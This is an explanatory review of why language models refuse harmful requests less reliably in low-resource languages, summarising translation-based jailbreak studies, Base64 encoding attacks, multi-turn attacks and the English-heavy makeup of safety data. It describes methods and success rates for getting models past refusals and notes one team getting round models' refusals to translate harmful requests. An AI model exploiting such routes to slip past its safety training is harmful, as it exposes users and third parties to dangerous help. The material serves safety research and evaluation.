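# Cross-lingual safety gaps in language models and their origin in imbalanced training data

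## How models learn languages and how they learn to refuse

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Models refuse these requests more reliably in some languages than in others. A model may refuse a request in English but answer the same request in Zulu. The safety gap is the difference between the model's rates of unsafe answers in the two languages. It tends to be widest for languages with little text on the web, some of which have tens of millions of speakers.

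Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) report in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, refused a harmful request in English but answered it in Zulu. Users without bad intentions can also run into this problem. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the same question about hiding self-harm to ChatGPT in four languages. The replies in English and Chinese were safe, while those in Thai and Swahili tended to be unsafe. Someone who asks that question in Swahili may well be in distress.

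The model and the request are the same in each case, apart from differences in translation quality, but the training data differs by language. Data in a language can be scarce at two stages. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, little of which is in Swahili. In safety training, which comes later and uses far less data, it learns from examples or preferences to refuse harmful requests, and few if any of those are in Swahili either. The remedy depends on which shortage causes the safety gap. A shortage of safety examples could be addressed cheaply by translating several thousand of them, but there is no web-sized body of Swahili text to add to pretraining.

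### Pretraining and the languages of the web

During pretraining, a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts its parameters to better predict each next token. The text isn't labeled by language. The model learns grammar, vocabulary and facts as by-products of prediction, and it gets the most practice in the languages that appear most often. Uneven language shares, the fractions of pretraining data written in each language, are therefore an obvious possible cause of cross-lingual safety gaps.

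Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that publishes the language shares of each new crawl. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English made up 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl and Persian 0.70%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which tests how well models command 30 languages, lists language shares from a crawl earlier that year beside numbers of speakers. A selection of those figures follows, with tiers that the next paragraphs explain.

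| Language | Share of pages (%) | English pages per page in the language | Speakers (millions) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | 1 | over 1,500 | high |
| German | 5.98 | 7 | 135 | high |
| Korean | 0.84 | 49 | 80 | medium |
| Thai | 0.37 | 111 | 70 | medium |
| Tamil | 0.049 | about 840 | 85 | low |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | about 1,080 | 0.37 | low |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003 | about 14,000 | 13 | low |

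A language's share of pages does not closely follow its number of speakers. Icelandic has almost as many pages as Tamil, though it has fewer than half a million speakers and Tamil has 85 million. Even a tiny share can be a lot of text. If a developer took ten trillion tokens in exactly these proportions, about 5 billion would be in Tamil and about 300 million in Kinyarwanda. The Kinyarwanda text alone would be on the order of 3,000 novels, more than most people read in a lifetime. This amount of text partly explains why models can use such languages at all.

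The calculation treats shares of pages as shares of tokens, but the two differ. Common Crawl's table counts each HTML page once, under the main language identified by an automatic detector that covers 160 languages. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that ChatGPT needed more tokens to encode the same content in less well-resourced scripts, so a given number of tokens holds less content in those scripts.

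Most safety studies sort languages into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl. High-resource languages have more than 1%, medium-resource languages 0.1 to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. Deng and colleagues sorted 30 languages this way in 2023, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same cut-offs. A language's tier can change over time, as with Bengali, which was low-resource in the 2023 list and medium-resource in the 2026 one. Other studies classify languages differently. Yong and colleagues treat Hindi and Arabic as high-resource, and Burkert and colleagues place Tamil in the middle of their own three tiers. A result for "low-resource languages" therefore depends on which languages the study included in that group.

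Researchers use web shares as a proxy for the data that a given model saw because most developers do not publish their training mixes. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) give this reason for using Common Crawl in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. Peppin and colleagues point out that developers often do not even list the languages a model supports.

A language's share of Common Crawl is a decent proxy for how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English text into 29 languages and back, and the quality of the result correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of that share. (On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.01% to 0.1% counts for as much as going from 0.1% to 1%.) The share is a weaker guide to how much attention a language got later in training. Korean has a smaller share than Czech, yet they put it a tier higher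 because the leading labs invest in training and testing their models in Korean. If a study found safer behaviour in Korean than in Czech, the amount of web text could not explain the difference.

### Safety training in three steps

A pretrained model continues text, so it may answer a harmful question, as many web pages do. Developers change this by training the model further, on much less data than pretraining used. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described what became the classic method, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness during training, so InstructGPT is more a forerunner of current safety training than an example of it. The same method teaches a model to refuse when the training data include harmful requests with refusals as the preferred answers.

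Training a model to refuse starts with supervised examples. People write good answers to sample requests, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and the model learns to produce similar answers. If every example is in English, none of them shows a refusal in Swahili or a Swahili request that should be refused.

The second step is a reward model with reinforcement learning. Labellers rank several answers to the same request, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred ones higher scores. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training makes this quantity small:

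$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The language model then writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Developers therefore have to choose languages for both the comparisons and the new requests. Adding Swahili requests takes relatively little work because nobody has to write the answers, but a reward model trained only on English comparisons may score the Swahili answers inaccurately.

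Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula but replaces the score $r$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $y$ for request $x$, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The language of the request and of both answers therefore affects the model directly, rather than through a reward model.

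*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recent multilingual version of refusal training that uses supervised examples first and then DPO. The data include harmless requests, some of them translated into the training languages, because otherwise the model would see short task requests paired almost only with refusals. For the DPO stage, the model generated three candidate answers to each harmful request, plus one refusal forced by a special instruction. The forced refusal is useful in languages where the model always answers harmful requests, because otherwise none of the candidates would be a refusal that DPO could mark as preferred.

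This second body of data is more English-heavy than the web, at least in the cases on record. InstructGPT's training data were over 96% English, leaving less than 4% for all other languages together, whereas German alone makes up 6% of the web. Peppin and colleagues describe the datasets for instruction training, the wider stage to which safety examples belong, as still almost entirely English in 2025. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) warns that its Llama 3 models may still produce harmful content, particularly in languages other than English.

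Many products add a filter, a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them, so a refusal that a user sees may not come from the model's own training. Filters have language gaps too. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the unsafe answers in an English test and about 80% in a multilingual one. Researchers who test a closed product from outside measure the model and any filter together.

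### How a model can follow a language it has seen little of

Even with so little Zulu data at both stages, a model often works well enough in Zulu to do harm. This is because of cross-lingual transfer, in which a behaviour trained in one language appears in another. Ouyang and colleagues saw an early sign of it in InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its later training data. GPT-3, which had the same pretraining, usually did not. InstructGPT had learned to do this mostly from English examples.

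Part of the explanation is that supposedly monolingual web datasets contain a good deal of text in other languages, as Peppin and colleagues note, so a model "trained on English" has usually been trained on many others too. The rest lies in how the model processes text. It uses the same set of parameters for every language, and each layer of the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Sentences with the same meaning tend to produce partly similar activations whatever language they are in, and researchers call these shared representations. If English training ties a behaviour to such a pattern, a Swahili sentence that produces a similar pattern can trigger the behaviour too.

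Aziz and colleagues tested this for harmfulness in three openly available models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless requests in the same languages. The result is the harmfulness direction, and a new request's score is how far its activations point along that direction. Without any retraining on low-resource languages, the score also separated harmful from harmless requests in languages such as Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. In most of the 23 languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations evidently contain some information about harm that is common to the languages, but the models don't necessarily use it.

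Transfer is also uneven. Burkert and colleagues found that models which translate competently do little better than chance at spotting hard grammatical errors in the same languages. This is a safety problem because an answer can convey harmful content without being grammatical.

So a safety gap can open wherever ability transfers further than refusal does. Yong and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation, a term from earlier work on jailbreaks for cases where a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Deng and colleagues say that pretraining gives a model multilingual ability that the later safety stage fails to regulate. Both accounts are plausible, but both rest on observing the answers of closed models. Yong and colleagues say they showed how the safeguards fail and not why, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what data GPT-4 was trained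 on. A language that is scarce on the web is also nearly always scarce in safety data, so a list of failure rates by language will fit either explanation. Telling the two apart takes experiments that change one dataset and hold the other fixed, or that examine the model's internals.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in English, and the same 200 translated into a low-resource language.

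| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, unsafe answer | 2 | 30 |
| Harmful request, refusal | 98 | 40 |
| Harmful request, nonsensical answer | 0 | 30 |
| Harmless request, refusal | 5 | 8 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer, here 2% in English and 30% in the other language. The term is standard even when nobody is attacking, as with the question about self-harm. The safety gap is the difference between the two rates, 28 percentage points. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, here 5% in English and 8% in the other language. It needs its own measurement because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0% and be useless. Over-refusal rates also depend heavily on which harmless requests are chosen. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange,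 2024) used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with harmless requests that look harmful at first glance. Models would have refused far fewer ordinary questions about cooking.

Studies most easily go wrong in how they classify the 30 nonsensical answers. Counting them as refusals makes the model appear to have refused 70 requests instead of 40, while counting them as unsafe doubles the attack success rate to 60%. If the developer improved the model's grasp of the language but changed nothing about its safety, these 30 answers would become intelligible. If they split between refusals and unsafe answers as the other 70 did, about 13 would be unsafe. The attack success rate would rise from 30% to 43%, even though the model would still refuse the same share of the requests it understands. Adding pretraining text in a language could therefore make a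 model look less safe in that language.

In Yong and colleagues' test of GPT-4, the low attack success rate in Hmong reflected confusion far more than caution. They labelled each reply as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. Unclear replies included endless repetition, misreadings, and replies that only named the language or translated the request. In Hmong, GPT-4 engaged with 29% of harmful requests, refused 5%, and gave unclear replies to 67%. In Scots Gaelic, it engaged with 43% and refused 45%. Scots Gaelic therefore had the higher attack success rate, but when unclear replies are excluded, GPT-4 engaged 86% of the time in Hmong and 49% in Scots Gaelic.

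Not every study uses these labels. Aziz and colleagues report refusal rates for harmful requests, which averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones across their three models. The other 56.1% of low-resource replies were not necessarily unsafe, since a reply can fail to refuse and still be useless. Deng and colleagues sort replies into safe, unsafe and invalid, and their "safe" includes harmless answers as well as refusals. Their unsafe rate is an attack success rate in the sense used here, but one minus their safe rate is not, because it also counts invalid replies.

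Translation errors can distort the count of harmful requests that models accept. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 supposedly harmful requests that models had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless when translated from English.

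## What tests with translated harmful requests have found

In 2023, two teams independently translated harmful English requests into other languages and counted the unsafe answers. Both tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results are comparable.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, and used Google Translate to translate them into twelve languages. They sent each translation to GPT-4, translated the reply back into English and labelled it by hand. The tiers below follow their grouping of languages by available data.

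| Tier | Attack success rate in each language (%) | Average (%) | Success in any of the four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Zulu 53.1, Scots Gaelic 43.1, Hmong 28.9, Guarani 16.0 | 35.2 | 79.0 |
| Medium | Bengali 13.3, Thai 10.4, Hebrew 7.1, Ukrainian 2.3 | 8.3 | 21.9 |
| High | Hindi 6.5, Arabic 3.7, Mandarin 2.7, Italian 0.6 | 3.4 | 11.0 |

The attack success rate in English was 1.0%, so the safety gap averaged 34 percentage points in low-resource languages, about 7 in medium-resource languages and 2 in high-resource languages. The fairly low rates in Guarani and Hmong mostly reflect confused replies. In Guarani, the replies to 66% of the requests were unclear.

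For comparison, the team also tried a popular jailbreak prompt, which is text that users add to a request to get a model to break its rules. It succeeded 56% of the time in English, barely more often than translating the request into Zulu. But the jailbreak prompt produced more detailed answers, so similar success rates don't mean the answers are equally useful.

The 79% in the table is the share of instructions that got an unsafe answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. No single language came near it. A combined rate is never lower than the highest single rate, and it rises when different instructions succeed in different languages. If the same instructions had succeeded every time, the four languages together would have reached only Zulu's 53%. If success in one language had been unrelated to success in another, the combined rate would have been

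$$1 - (0.469 \times 0.569 \times 0.712 \times 0.840) \approx 84\%$$

where each number in the brackets is the share of instructions that did not succeed in one of the languages. The observed 79% is much closer to this second case. Which instructions GPT-4 answered evidently depended a lot on the language, and in Hmong and Guarani it must have depended partly on which ones the model understood.

Some of the gap between the 79% and the 1% in English comes from the number of attempts, since the 79% counts four attempts per instruction and the English figure counts one. The high-resource group gives a rough idea of this effect. Its average rate is 3.4%, but the rate rises to 11% when success in any of four languages counts. The combined rate is suited to measuring the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, while the risk for a Zulu speaker who asks once is closer to the 53%.

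### MultiJail and accidental misuse

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, three from each Common Crawl tier. Native speakers translated the requests and other native speakers checked a sample, so machine translation errors in the requests can't explain the gaps the test found. But Google Translate turned the answers back into English before GPT-4 graded them. In a pilot, GPT-4's labels agreed well with human graders' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

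The team first sent the requests on their own, to imitate users who get unsafe answers by accident. These are the percentages of unsafe answers.

| Model | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Any language tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 27.3 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The ratios to English would be much larger but less reliable, because ChatGPT gave only two unsafe answers in English and GPT-4 only three.

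ChatGPT's low-resource rate is high largely because of Bengali, where the rate was 28.3%. The other two languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average. If Bengali had already been in the medium tier in 2023, ChatGPT's rate would have been 15.6% for medium-resource languages and 8.3% for low-resource ones, the reverse of the reported trend. GPT-4's rate would still have been higher for low-resource languages, at 8.9% compared with 6.3% for medium-resource ones. The pilot also supports the trend. It covered ten languages from each tier, and ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high-resource group to 55% in the low-resource group. However, the pilot used only 15 requests, which OpenAI had designed to get past safeguards, and translated them with a program.

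To imitate deliberate misuse, Deng and colleagues then added an English jailbreak prompt to every request. ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72.1% in English and an average of 80.9% in the other languages. GPT-4's rose to 28.3% in English and an average of 40.7% in the others. The tier of the language now made little difference, and they suspect that the jailbreak prompt dominated the model's decision. When an unsafe answer in any language counted, the rates were 99.4% for ChatGPT and 79.1% for GPT-4. The 79.1% is not comparable to the other team's 79%, because it was measured with the jailbreak prompt.

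The two teams got similar results when they tested GPT-4 in the same language, even though they used different requests and different ways of translating and grading. The rates were 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali, 2.7% and 3.5% in Mandarin, and 0.6% and 2.5% in Italian. The much higher rates in the first study come mainly from its choice of languages. Bengali is near the upper limit of web text for the low-resource tier, while Zulu has roughly a hundredth of that limit. A tier average can therefore hide most of the variation between languages.

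### Later models

The 2023 models are out of date, and developers have had time to respond. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI of their findings before publishing them. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) did a partial retest, sending MultiJail requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

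They conclude that translation alone has become mostly ineffective, and compare their results with a rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues. That figure fits the results with the added jailbreak prompt. It can't be the rate for plain translation, because ChatGPT's rates for Swahili and Javanese add up to only 16.5%, so the Swahili rate was at most that. The correct baseline is therefore far lower, and compared with GPT-4's 2023 average of 8.9% in Swahili and Javanese, it's hard to see any clear improvement. The Zulu results are more encouraging. Six of the seven models had rates of 10% or less, compared with 53% for GPT-4, although the requests were different.

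The retest was also small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 requests that Google Translate had handled unusually well, so one extra harmful answer changes a rate by about two percentage points. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the effect of language was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). A test of this size could easily miss a gap of five percentage points.

They found a different pattern in conversations that approach a harmful goal over several turns. On average, the models gave harmful answers in 73% of these conversations in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The safety gap was negative, meaning that the models were less safe in English, because the English safeguards had already failed and because the models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in Zulu and Xhosa. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across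 Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) also found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Other tests still find wide gaps. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. But the test used only 14 requests per language, and the English ones were blunt, while the others had a cultural framing such as folklore or historical research. The grading program also looked for English refusal phrases, so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. Some of the gap may well be due to language, but this design can't separate that from the effects of framing and grading.

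*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, as judged by an automatic classifier. These gaps are among the widest on record, but the model may not have given useful help, because models of this kind can be very weak in such languages. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the larger and newer Qwen3 32B understood 99% of requests in English and 8% in Yoruba. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% in Yoruba, so poor comprehension is a much less likely explanation for gaps in Google's models.

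### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, the most languages of any test. It reported bypass rates, meaning the share of the requests a model answered safely in English that it then answered unsafely in translation. Average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

This conditioning excludes requests that the model answers unsafely even in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and to 40 in another language. The safety gap is 20 percentage points, but the bypass rate depends on how many requests failed in both languages. If the 40 include all 20 English failures, then 20 of the other 80 requests failed only in translation, and the bypass rate is 25%. If the 40 include only 10 of them, then 30 of the 80 failed only in translation, and the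 rate is 37.5%.

A bypass rate can be high even where there is no safety gap. If a model gave unsafe answers to a random 30% of requests in every language, it would be equally unsafe in all of them, yet 30% of the requests it answered safely in English would get unsafe answers in translation. Real models are not that random, but many answer borderline requests inconsistently. Interpreting a bypass rate requires knowing how often the same requests would get unsafe answers on a second try in English, perhaps in slightly different words. Migone's 21.9% to 44.4% are therefore not safety gaps and aren't directly comparable with the 34 points for GPT-4.

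*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (Welo Data, 2025), which appears to be an earlier account of the same project, does report gaps, with unsafe rates up to 25 points higher in low-resource languages than in English. The models fall into four groups, with rises of 20 to 25 points, about 15, 6 to 9, and less than 6. Models in the last group had high unsafe rates in every language, including English, which left little room for a gap. The test used about 210,000 model-request pairs, or roughly 270 requests per language for each model, and some of the requests were harmless.

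Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (which include Zulu and Yoruba) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If the unsafe rate were 30% in the Indo-European group, it would be 41 to 45% in the others. Word order, the only grammatical feature tested, made no meaningful difference. The company took the family pattern as a sign that models are safer in languages with more available data.

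Migone more cautiously reports that the families rank in broadly the same order for all the models, but that this ordering is confounded with degenerate translations, meaning output in which the translation program has broken down. All ten models received the same translated requests, so if the program handled one family badly, every model would have faced garbled requests in that family, and the result would look like a shared weakness of the models. Bad translations can't so easily explain why some models do worse than others in a particular family. This variation between models was statistically significant and remained so under all of Migone's controls, so it's the firmer of the two findings.

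Translation distorts requests more in some languages than in others. In an audit for *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), between 74% and 96.6% of translated requests kept their full meaning and intent, depending on the language, and at least 93.6% kept the harmful intent. The audit covered only a few languages, all of which probably have better translation tools than many of Migone's 78 languages.

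The test does not establish which model is safest, because the ranking can depend on how researchers use the English answers to choose which requests count. They might count the requests that each model answered safely in English, or only those that all the models answered safely. Migone compared three such schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, even though their answers were the same. Rankings of models by multilingual safety are therefore doubtful unless researchers have checked whether they hold under different schemes.

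Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026), and the company sells the multilingual training data that developers would buy to close the gap. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent replication, though not to dismiss the results, and the 2026 paper discloses problems that the company's publicity left out. The models tested are also no longer the newest, since Welo Data (2025) announced the first results in November 2025.

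### What governments and developers test

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with far more human checking, run by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Swahili. Native speakers checked the translations, and human annotators made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable.

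The share of acceptable answers in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English share for both models. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English even though they are not low-resource languages. Protection against jailbreak attempts was the weakest of the five areas tested. An acceptable answer had to be relevant as well as safe, so a garbled reply counted against the model, whereas in the GPT-4 test it lowered the attack success rate. Garbled and invented content was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, so some of the shortfall in those languages may reflect the models' poor language ability.

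The annotators also noticed answers that did not fit neatly into "refusal" or "compliance". In Swahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A grader that looks for words of refusal would mark these answers as safe. The institutes also had a language model grade the answers, and its grades differed materially from the annotators' in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. The same problem could also affect Migone's test, where an automatic grader scored answers in dozens of languages with less text than Japanese. Welo Data says the grader agreed closely with expert human judgments, but a grader can agree with experts overall and still grade poorly in particular languages.

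In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, described safety training outside English as rare and limited to a handful of high-resource languages. Its brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, concerns tests of whether models will help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with serious cyberattacks. These tests are especially concentrated in English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, although *How I Aligned Your Model* has extended both training and test data to 60.

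In a brief that gives recommendations but no failure rates, the Frontier Model Forum says it remains unclear whether safety losses outside English come from the models, the filters around them or both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, validating automatic graders in each language, and reporting results by language instead of as a single score.

Some developers publish results by language in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages. The model refused 0.06% of harmless requests. These are very good results, but the languages were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, none of them low-resource. Anthropic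 later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so newer models don't always do better.

A test using a list of languages like that one would probably have missed the original problem. Three of the list's non-English languages were also in the first test of GPT-4, where attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time in Mandarin, 3.7% in Arabic and 6.5% in Hindi, compared with 53% in Zulu.

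## The view that safety training covers too few languages

The simplest explanation for these gaps is that developers teach models to refuse harmful requests in too few languages. Pretraining makes a model usable in dozens of languages, including some that its developer never meant to support. Most safety data are in English, so a model may have learned to answer in Zulu but not to refuse in it. This explanation requires the model to be fairly good at Zulu, because a model that knew no Zulu could not give harmful help in it.

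### Mismatched generalisation

The idea goes back to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who asked in *Jailbroken* why GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 still gave harmful answers after extensive safety training. They proposed two causes. The first, competing objectives, occurs when a request makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining data are larger and more varied than safety data, so the model learns abilities that its safety training never covered.

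Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had evidently learned to read Base64 during pretraining, and it gave harmful answers to encoded requests. Its safety data probably contained nothing similar. They listed translation into other languages as a related case. Developers claimed at the time that safety training generalised across languages, and the Base64 result gave reason to doubt how far it did.

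They concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that making models larger might worsen the mismatch if safety training did not keep up. A developer who adds Hausa text to pretraining but no Hausa refusals to safety training could therefore make the model more dangerous in Hausa.

A later result with Base64 fits this view. Yong and colleagues tried Base64 on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it worked for only 0.2% of harmful requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard. If the safeguard was extra training, OpenAI closed the gap without new pretraining, but the safeguard could equally have been a filter.

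When Yong and colleagues explained their own results as mismatched generalisation, they blamed unequal safety data across languages. That was an inference. They had better evidence about ability, because many of GPT-4's replies in low-resource languages were coherent, on topic and harmful. Their labels also allow a rough separation of ability from refusal. If $a$ is the share of harmful requests that get a clear reply, and $r$ is the share of those clear replies that are refusals, then

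$$\text{attack success rate} = a \times (1 - r)$$

| Language | Clear replies, $a$ (%) | Refusals among clear replies, $r$ (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 99.0 | 1.0 |
| Mandarin | 98.7 | 97.3 | 2.7 |
| Bengali | 94.0 | 85.9 | 13.3 |
| Scots Gaelic | 88.3 | 51.2 | 43.1 |
| Zulu | 70.2 | 24.4 | 53.1 |
| Guarani | 34.2 | 53.4 | 16.0 |
| Hmong | 33.5 | 13.8 | 28.9 |

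In most of these languages, refusal drops much more than ability. GPT-4 gave 70% as many clear replies in Zulu as in English, but refused in only a quarter of them. Missing safety data would produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if refusing takes a better grasp of a language than answering does. In that case, Zulu safety data might not help much. Guarani is hard to reconcile with any simple explanation, because GPT-4 gave unclear replies about as often in Guarani as in Hmong, yet refused in nearly four times as large a share of its clear replies.

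### How much of the safety data is English

Most developers don't publish their safety data, so the available counts cover published research instead. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, excluding the 28% that were not about language model safety. English-only papers consistently outnumbered all the others, and their lead grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment and jailbreaks, the two topics closest to refusal. About half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied.

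They also looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models that came with a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers). The true number may be higher, since developers can do such training without reporting it.

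Safety datasets are also mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English, 10 only in Chinese, and one each only in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. One of these 16 covered 106 languages by automatic translation, and the other 143 datasets together covered 31.

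These figures mainly show that researchers test safety in English, and they are weaker evidence about training. Researchers built 112 of the 144 datasets to test models, and only 6 consist of good example conversations made specifically for training. A developer's private training data could differ, although InstructGPT's was almost entirely English.

The shortage has practical causes. According to *How I Aligned Your Model*, recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive, and language models often refuse to translate harmful requests. The team got around the refusals and turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages.

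### What developers report

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that in Meta's experiments, safety knowledge in English did not readily transfer to other languages, partly because safety policies are subtle and depend on local context. Meta concluded that it had to collect high-quality safety data for each language. How it divided this data among languages also had a significant effect. Some languages benefited from transfer, while others needed more data of their own.

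This statement is valuable evidence because Meta could see and change the data. But it includes no figures or language names, so outsiders can't check it. Meta's red team was less definite about the cause, saying that unsafe answers in lower-resource languages could have come from a lack of safety data, weak generalisation or less testing. It added that answers in those languages were often too poor to help an attacker much.

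Meta's safety tests for Llama 3 covered the eight languages the model supported. In their 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues point out that six of the eight are high-resource, and that other developers have since adapted Llama 3 to other languages, such as Indonesian. Users can therefore adapt a model to languages that its safety training did not cover.

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models whose main languages are English, Spanish and Catalan, also says that safety does not transfer well across languages. But it cites earlier studies for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

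Recent open models vary more than these statements suggest. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Olmo 3.1 gave unsafe answers to none of 200 harmful requests in English and to 13.7% of the translated versions, averaged over 60 languages. Qwen3.5 stayed below 1% in both. Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), although Meta doesn't list most of the 60 languages as supported. The comparison is imperfect because the translated versions also changed some details of each request. Still, a model can evidently be as safe in dozens of languages as in English. Without knowing what safety data Qwen's developers used, outsiders can't tell whether Qwen3.5's result comes from broad language coverage or good transfer between languages.

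### Self-Defence, an early repair

Deng and colleagues, who built MultiJail, also tried extending safety training to more languages. In their method, Self-Defence, a model generates its own multilingual safety data. They began with 50 English pairs of requests and answers. Harmful requests made up 30% of these, and the rest were ordinary questions, included so that the model wouldn't overfit to safety. Translating the pairs into the nine other MultiJail languages brought the total to 500, and they fine-tuned ChatGPT on the full set.

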